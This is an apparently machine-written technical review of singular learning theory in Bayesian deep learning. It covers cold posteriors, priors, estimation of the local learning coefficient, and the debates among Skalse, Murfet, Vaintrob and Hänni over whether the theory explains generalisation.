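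Their result does not show that priors are unimportant. A poor approximation of the posterior may also hide differences between priors. They kept each prior's parameters fixed, so they compared shapes but not widths, and they did not test priors designed for a particular architecture or placed directly on functions. They advise choosing the inference method first and tuning the temperature second, before spending much effort on simple priors.

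Reinforcement learning may be more sensitive to the prior, because an agent has to act before it has much data. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian versions of deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward from each action. On simplified Atari games, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures, performance was clearly better at lower temperatures. The paper reports that earlier researchers attributed the cold-posterior effect to poorly chosen priors. It also cites a theorem that tempering stops affecting predictions when the sample is large, but an agent early in training has only a small sample.

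These studies suggest several possible causes of the cold-posterior effect. Data augmentation explains much of the original image result, and approximation error is a likely cause in mean-field methods. The prior remains a plausible cause in some settings, especially with little data, but the effect alone does not show how much the prior matters.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Bayesian neural networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had been the most accurate on ordinary test images, but on the corrupted images they were less accurate than ensembles of separately trained networks. At high intensities, they were less accurate than even a single network trained by SGD.

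The prior could produce this pattern. Suppose 100 of the inputs to a hidden unit are always zero in training. The likelihood then doesn't depend on their weights, so the posterior for those weights equals the prior at every sample size. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior variance of 1/5 for CIFAR-10. If a corruption raises all 100 inputs to 0.5, the weights add a random signal with a standard deviation of

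√(100 × 0.5² × 0.2) ≈ 2.2

to the unit. Each sampled network receives a different random signal. Training with weight decay, by contrast, pulls the unused weights to zero, so the same corruption adds nothing.

CIFAR-10 photographs don't have pixels that are always zero, but the same argument applies to any pattern nearly absent from the training images, such as fine-grained noise. The training data barely constrain the weights that respond to such patterns, and more photographs of the same kind would constrain them only slowly. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 would reduce the random signal in the example to 0.22, because the variance of a cold normal prior is T times the original variance. Izmailov and colleagues found that lower temperatures made predictions considerably more robust to noise in the test images, though this doesn't prove that unconstrained weights were the cause.

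### The artificial prior in estimates of the learning coefficient

Researchers can calculate the learning coefficient exactly only for a few kinds of network. For others they estimate the local learning coefficient around the trained weights w*, and the standard estimator introduces a prior of its own. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* gives the formula in full. It samples weights from a distribution proportional to

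exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where β is an inverse temperature. The estimate is

nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

The second term in the exponent is a normal prior centred on w*, with variance 1/γ for each weight. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that a larger γ keeps the samples closer to w*. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* explains that this prior replaces the sharp boundary of a neighbourhood in the mathematical definition. This normal prior is unrelated to the prior φ that an analyst might hold, which doesn't appear in the estimator.

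A direct calculation shows how γ affects the result. If the loss rises quadratically in some direction with curvature h, that direction should contribute ½ to the coefficient. With sampling noise left out, the estimator gives

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

It therefore counts a direction almost fully if h is well above γ/(nβ) and hardly at all if h is well below it. The table uses n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, so nβ is about 1,086. The last column applies the estimator at the centre of the crossing K = ½a²b². The exact coefficient is ½ in all three columns.

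| γ | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.001 | Centre of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

At the crossing, the estimate is too low even for small γ, because the multiplicity of 2 adds a correction that shrinks only like 1/log n. If γ is very small, the samples can also drift away from w* to a region with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Chen and colleagues, who used γ = 1 and 500 sampling steps, got negative values at some highly singular points, although the estimates still ranked the points correctly.

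Published sampler settings vary widely. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used γ = 0.01 with nβ = 30, after a calibration sweep. By the formula above, the resulting estimate counts directions with curvatures well above 0.0003. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used γ = 5 in one experiment and γ = 1 in four others, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003. Estimates from such different settings are not directly comparable.

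*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measured the effect by varying only the sampler on one trained model. The estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ at several step sizes. The paper attributes this to exponential growth in the volume of parameters the sampler can reach as it becomes less localised. The quadratic formula could also produce such a pattern if the network's curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each tenfold increase in γ would then remove about the same number of directions from the count.

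The sampler adds further error. Most of these studies use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. Steps that are too large produce samples from the wrong distribution, while steps that are too small keep the samples near w* and the estimate close to zero. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks with between 100,000 and 100 million parameters, for which the true coefficient is known. All the samplers used a normal prior centred on the starting weights. Those that adapt the step size for each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, gave the most accurate estimates.

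Even perfect samples would give the values in the table, so a better sampler does not remove the dependence on γ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) therefore treats the localisation radius as the scale at which to examine the loss. Running the sampler for longer tests whether the estimate is stable at that scale, but not whether it would be the same at another. The paper recommends repeating the estimate at several radii and looking for features that persist across them.

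## What the theorem does and does not say about generalisation

Much of the interest in singular learning theory outside statistics comes from the hope that it explains why neural networks predict well on data they have not seen. Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that it does not explain this. The disagreement is partly about the prior, which drops out of the theory's leading terms but may still determine what a network learns from limited data.

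### Skalse's argument

A large network can fit its training data with many different functions, most of which predict badly on new data. To show this, Skalse suggests training a network on all the MNIST digits, with correct labels on the training images and random labels on the test images. The network will often fit all of these labels, so it can represent functions that are right on the training images and useless on the test images. Yet a network trained only on the training images usually finds a function that also works on the test images. Redundant parameters can't explain this, because they don't rule out the bad functions. The network must have an inductive bias, meaning a preference among functions that fit the training data equally well.

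For a Bayesian learner, this bias comes from the prior over parameters and the parameter–function map. Skalse argues that singular learning theory abstracts away from both, and therefore cannot explain generalisation. He also thinks the limit of infinite data is the wrong case to study. Classical learning theory already guarantees that a learner which minimises its training error will approach the best error it can achieve as the data grows, if its VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly it can label data, is finite. The puzzle is why networks do well with far less data than that guarantee needs to be useful.

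*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter–function map, so the theory does take the map into account. This is correct, but it only partly answers Skalse. The map determines λ, and the theorem gives the free energy and the expected loss in terms of λ, but someone still has to work out λ for the network in question and explain why it is low. Skalse's premise is more accurate for the prior, since all ordinary priors share the same λ.

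### Testing the polynomial example

To show that a low λ need not mean a simple function, Skalse describes a learner with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In Skalse's example, the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. Skalse considers the constant function the simplest, but says that x⁴ has the lowest λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

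Skalse made two corrections to the example. In the first version, the coefficients were in the opposite order, with θ₁ as the constant term. A commenter objected that the constant solution then had by far the lowest λ, since any of the other 14 parameters could vary, and Skalse reversed the order. He also changed the data point, which had been (0, 0). Daniel Murfet, discussing the original order, was unsure which of two functions had the lower λ.

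The learning coefficient λ is the same for all five functions in both versions, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. If every input equals 1, K is half the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the five coefficients. One parameter, θ₁, enters that sum linearly, so the optimal set is a smooth surface with λ = ½ and m = 1 at every point.

Suppose instead that the inputs are spread out and one of the five functions is the truth. All five coefficients must then be correct. Each adds ½ to λ, whether its true value is zero or not, because a product of several parameters has the same exponent at a crossing as on a smooth surface. So λ is 5/2 whichever function is the truth. The commenter's count of 14 free parameters is wrong because one can vary either θ₂ or θ₃ while keeping their product at zero, but not both.

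Only the multiplicity changes. Under the corrected order it is:

| True function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |

The formula therefore gives x⁴ a lower free energy than the constant, by 4 log log n. This bias is in the direction Skalse claimed, but it has a different source.

With one data point, the bias comes from the prior mass near each function. If every parameter has a uniform prior between −2 and 2, we can compare the mass of parameters whose five coefficients are all within some tolerance of those of x⁴ with the corresponding mass for the constant function.

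| Tolerance | Odds for x⁴ over 1, prior from −2 to 2 | Odds for x⁴ over 1, prior from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 122 | 22 |

A product of five numbers is often close to zero and seldom close to one, so the learner is more likely to switch the constant term off. The single observation hardly changes these odds, since both functions fit it. Widening the prior cuts the odds by a factor of three or more, and a smooth prior concentrated near 1 for the last five parameters could reverse them. So the example illustrates Skalse's premise about the prior and the map better than it illustrates his claim about λ.

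His more general claim is easy to support with a different model. In

f(x) = ax² + b³,

the function x² has λ = ½ + 1/6 = 2/3, while the constant function 1 has λ = 1. Moving the cube from b to a swaps the two values. If all the parameters lie between −2 and 2, both versions can represent either function, and no two parameter settings give the same function. What lowers λ is the flatness of b³ near zero. A uniform prior on b also gives the coefficient b³ a density that is infinite at zero, so the choice of map here has the same effect as one of the extraordinary priors discussed earlier.

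One defender called the polynomial example pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere in parameter space, whereas in neural networks the informative symmetries appear only at some weights. In a ReLU network with one input, for example, two neighbouring straight pieces of the function can line up, and the hidden joint between them can then move without changing the output. Simpler functions have more such hidden joints. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but said it depends on how the functions are parametrised. The polynomial's symmetries are also less uniform than the defender suggested, because the curve θ₂θ₃ = c becomes a cross when c is zero, which changes m.

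### How large models can generalise, and why networks do

Murfet's main reply in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* was to separate two questions. The first is how a model can generalise at all when it has far more parameters than the BIC would favour. The second is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalise on the data people care about. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit, the variance condition and the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD. He said its existing results are far from answering the second. The results specific to networks were values of λ for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work by Miki Aoyagi on deep linear networks, where λ stays bounded as the depth grows.

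Murfet also explained why λ does not measure the simplicity Skalse had in mind. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, so it measures the information needed to specify the function from scratch. The learning coefficient λ measures the information needed to refine a parameter that is already nearly right. Murfet therefore calls it microscopic, in contrast to a region's total prior volume, which enters only at constant order.

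He still thinks the theory makes progress on the second question. λ and the singular fluctuation ν control how far the expected loss exceeds that of the best parameter, so the question becomes why, on natural data, networks have low λ, low ν and a best parameter with low loss. Skalse accepted that this reduction is relevant and non-trivial, but he expects more from studying the parameter–function map directly. The prior still matters after the reduction, because an ordinary prior can change ν.

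By the end of the exchange, Skalse and Murfet disagreed about little of the mathematics. Skalse accepted Watanabe's theorems and agreed that the theory answers the first of Murfet's questions. His criticism, he said, was that it does not answer the second. He agreed that his polynomial is pathological and that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. He also thought the theory might explain phase transitions during training, and he added a note to his post directing readers to Murfet's clarification.

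Murfet conceded that proponents had presented the theory in a way that could mislead. He had met people who believed it had resolved the second question, and he called Skalse's criticism of the messaging fair. He now valued the theory for helping to understand phase transitions and emergent structure. Liam Carroll, whose tutorial "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor" was one of Skalse's targets, defended the title, saying it was ambiguous. He suggested that the criticism was really of the theory's proponents, since Watanabe makes no such claims about deep learning.

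### When low λ goes with simplicity

A commenter on Skalse's post sketched how one might connect λ to simplicity in networks. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner's network has four. There are several ways to switch off the spare unit, which gives the optimal set extra directions and lowers λ. If the true function requires all four units, there is no spare unit to lower λ. The one-unit network described earlier follows the same pattern, with λ equal to ½ when the true function is zero and 1 when it is a tanh curve.

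Skalse replied that the argument assumes that small networks describe the world well, which is what it needs to explain. The commenter answered that this is a reasonable assumption about how the data arise. Both accept the calculation of λ. Concluding from it that networks will predict well on images or text also requires a fact about such data that the theorem cannot provide.

Skalse's own explanation rests on the empirical claims that random weights produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones, and that training by SGD resembles sampling at random from the weights that fit the data. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support both claims for small networks. But another commenter noticed a gap in this account too. A general result from information theory limits the probability that a simple parameter–function map can give to a complex function. This result applies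 to polynomials as much as to networks, and it sets only an upper limit, so a map can also give very little probability to many simple functions. Neither a general bias towards simplicity nor the free energy formula explains why networks give non-negligible probability to most of the simple functions that matter in practice.

A further limitation applies even if λ is low. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* points out that the basic theory does not identify which parts of the posterior belong to the same hypothesis. Parameters that agree on the training distribution may behave quite differently elsewhere. The discussion suggests, as a guess, grouping parameters by whether they produce the same outputs and the same hidden representations on the training data.

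Skalse also doubts that the most singular points dominate the posterior in real networks, because that result relies on the loss being analytic. His counterexample is the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on the same cross as x²y². If both parameters have uniform priors between 0 and 1, the share of the posterior outside the square where both are below 0.1 tends to 90%. For x²y² that share falls to zero, but only very slowly, as the earlier calculation showed. The counterexample is sound, but the difference would be hard to notice at ordinary sample sizes.

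### Exact singularities and finite data

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects to applying the theorem to real networks, even if they learn in a perfectly Bayesian way. Besides warning about errors in high dimensions, he argues that singularities are fragile. Almost any small change to a singular function removes its special flatness, except where the flatness comes from symmetries built into the architecture. The theorem uses the exact K for infinite data, so an idealised version of K can have a different learning coefficient even if it differs only slightly from the true one.

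For example, in the regression y = b³x + noise, with b uniform between −1 and 1, λ is 1/6 if the true slope is exactly zero and ½ if it is 0.001. When the slope is 0.001, and ignoring sampling noise, the free energy grows at a rate of 0.17 per unit of log n at ten thousand observations, 0.46 at a million and 0.51 at a hundred million. A researcher with ten thousand observations would therefore do better to use 1/6 as the coefficient, even though the exact value for that slope is ½.

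Here the idealised singularity is still a good guide over a wide range of sample sizes, because the only small quantity is either detectable or not. Vaintrob argues that large networks have no such clean separation. His main example is a linear network that represents a matrix as the product of two thinner ones, as in LoRA, a method for adapting large models by training few parameters. The free energy depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in independent directions. In the idealised theory, some of these are exactly zero and the others are large. In trained networks, according to Vaintrob, most of them follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

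Detecting a singular value of size s takes roughly 1/s² observations. If α is ½, the hundredth value becomes detectable at around 100 observations and the thousandth at around 1,000, so the detectable values are never all large while the rest are negligible. Vaintrob reports that the singular approximation then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. He doesn't give the full calculation, and he acknowledges that fitting a fixed matrix is only a rough model of LoRA.

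His other example is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a fixed number. A mean-field calculation, which experiments confirmed, treats each neuron as an independent draw from one distribution and gives the network's free energy to first order. The leading coefficient is a numerical integral, whereas a learning coefficient is always a rational number.

Vaintrob notes that approximations in physics often work much better than their guarantees, so he doesn't take worst-case errors as proof that the theory fails. He praises the experiments done under the theory's name, but objects that they measure thermodynamic quantities such as free energy, which exist with or without a singularity, and that researchers then credit the singularity for the results. In 2023, a commenter on Skalse's post, apparently Vaintrob, expected realistic datasets to be large enough to reveal approximate singularities.

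### A network that learns zero

Vaintrob later worked through a case chosen to favour the theory, in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. The network is

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x),

with 256 parameters and normally distributed inputs, and the true function is zero. Setting all the output weights aᵢ to zero gives the right answer for any bᵢ. This imposes 128 conditions, and Vaintrob took λ to be 64.

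That value is much too high, as Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral candidate at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in the comments. One can see why by expanding tanh in powers of x. The output then depends on the sums of aᵢbᵢ, of aᵢbᵢ³, of aᵢbᵢ⁵ and so on. If all the bᵢ are smaller than ε^(1/(4p+2)), every sum after the first p is negligible, and the first p sums impose only p conditions on the output weights. Adding up the exponents for h hidden units gives

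λ ≤ (h + p² + p)/(4p + 2)

for any whole number p from 1 up to √h. With h = 128 and p = 11, the bound is 5.65. For comparison, the BIC would use 128. This is a good illustration of Murfet's first point, that a model with many parameters can have a small complexity penalty.

Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the limit is reached only with too many observations to matter. He breaks the network's output into Hermite polynomials, a standard set of independent patterns for normally distributed inputs. The squared strength of the k-th pattern falls roughly like e^(−π√k), and only odd-numbered patterns occur. A pattern whose squared strength is much less than 1/n has no noticeable effect on the fit to n observations. At a million observations, ignoring constant factors, only about ten patterns matter, so the measured coefficient should be no more than about five.

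This was far below the supposed limit of 64, and by the same estimate, reaching that limit would take at least about 10²² observations. For the corrected limit of 5.65, the estimated minimum is only a few million. The true number could be higher, because the number of patterns gives only an upper bound on the measured coefficient. The correction therefore weakens the objection considerably for this network, but the objection becomes stronger again as the network widens. The bound on λ grows like √h/2, and if λ itself grows at that rate, a network with a million hidden units would need about 10⁶¹ observations.

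Vaintrob also measured the coefficient by sampling and found that it grew roughly like the square of log n. This implies that the free energy grows like the cube of log n, whereas in the theorem's limit it grows linearly in log n. He cautions that such sampling is unreliable at low temperatures. At finite n, the prior on the bᵢ affects more than a constant term in the free energy. A narrower prior makes the higher patterns weaker, so fewer of them matter at a given sample size, although λ stays the same.

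Gerraty tended to accept the revised argument for tanh but questioned how widely it applies. With linear units instead of tanh, λ is ½ at every width, so the amount of data needed to reach the limit need not increase as the network grows. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have much lower coefficients, and that networks with some unusual activation functions would too. The amount of data needed therefore depends on the architecture as well as the number of parameters.

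### The exchange of June 2026

The argument resumed in June 2026 in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a post about theories of very wide networks. A reader asked whether singular learning theory had not already explained why SGD generalises in networks with more parameters than data. Murfet said it had not. The theory gives a framework in which Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalise poorly, and he thinks knowing this earlier would have spared theorists years of confusion. He also expects that the posterior probabilities of different regions will turn out to determine much of what SGD does, but regards that as future work.

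The main critic was apparently Kaarel Hänni, whom the post thanks and who was working on a related proof with Vaintrob. He objected that letting n go to infinity in a fixed network is the opposite of having more parameters than data. He added that the parameters implementing one function usually spread over much of the parameter space, so a small neighbourhood of one parameter represents them poorly. He also thinks a good theory should distinguish between priors scaled in different ways as the network widens, since he expects some scalings to generalise well and others badly. At any fixed width, the learning coefficient is the same for all of these priors, so it cannot distinguish between them.

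Murfet rejected the claim that the theory is about infinite data. Its central quantity, K, is an average over the data distribution, and much of the mathematics concerns how averages over a finite sample differ from it. The free energy formula becomes more accurate as the sample size n grows, and we can't rule out in advance that the omitted terms are larger than the leading ones at a given n. But the same is true of other asymptotic expansions, which scientists routinely use with success in statistics and physics. Finding out whether this one works for a particular network requires experiments.

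Hänni accepted that his argument was not conclusive, but he guessed that in most reasonable cases a Bayesian network already favours the function that generalises correctly at sample sizes where the terms the theory omits are still larger than the terms it keeps. He believed this weakly in general, fairly strongly for networks with somewhat more parameters than data, and strongly for very wide ones. He asked whether Murfet would guess the opposite, but the thread contains no answer. He also argued that experiments are not the only way to settle the question, because one can estimate the omitted terms, or calculate them exactly in simple cases.

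In one of Hänni's examples, learning means keeping exactly the parameters whose outputs match the training labels to within a fixed precision. These parameters fill a region with positive prior mass V. The mass of parameters with error below ε never falls below V, however small ε is, so λ is zero. The free energy therefore tends to −log V, which depends entirely on the prior and the parameter–function map. If V is e^(−1,000), the penalty is 1,000 at every large sample size, and the terms that grow with sample size contribute nothing. The same holds for the networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on seven-bit strings, where each function corresponds to a region of weights with positive volume.

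The remaining disagreement is about magnitudes. At the sample size where a network begins to generalise, the log posterior odds between a function that generalises and one that only fits the training data contain a part that grows with n and a part that depends on the prior and the global shape of the parameter space. Murfet expects the growing part to be informative often enough to be worth testing, while Hänni expects the other part to be larger in networks with many parameters. The existing evidence suggests that the answer depends on network size. In the polygon experiment, which used a very small network, the growing terms predicted the change of solution well. In the linear network with 100 hidden units and mean-field scaling, the prior's preference between two maps was much larger than the complexity penalty at ten thousand observations. No one has yet made the same comparison for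 a network of the size used in practice.
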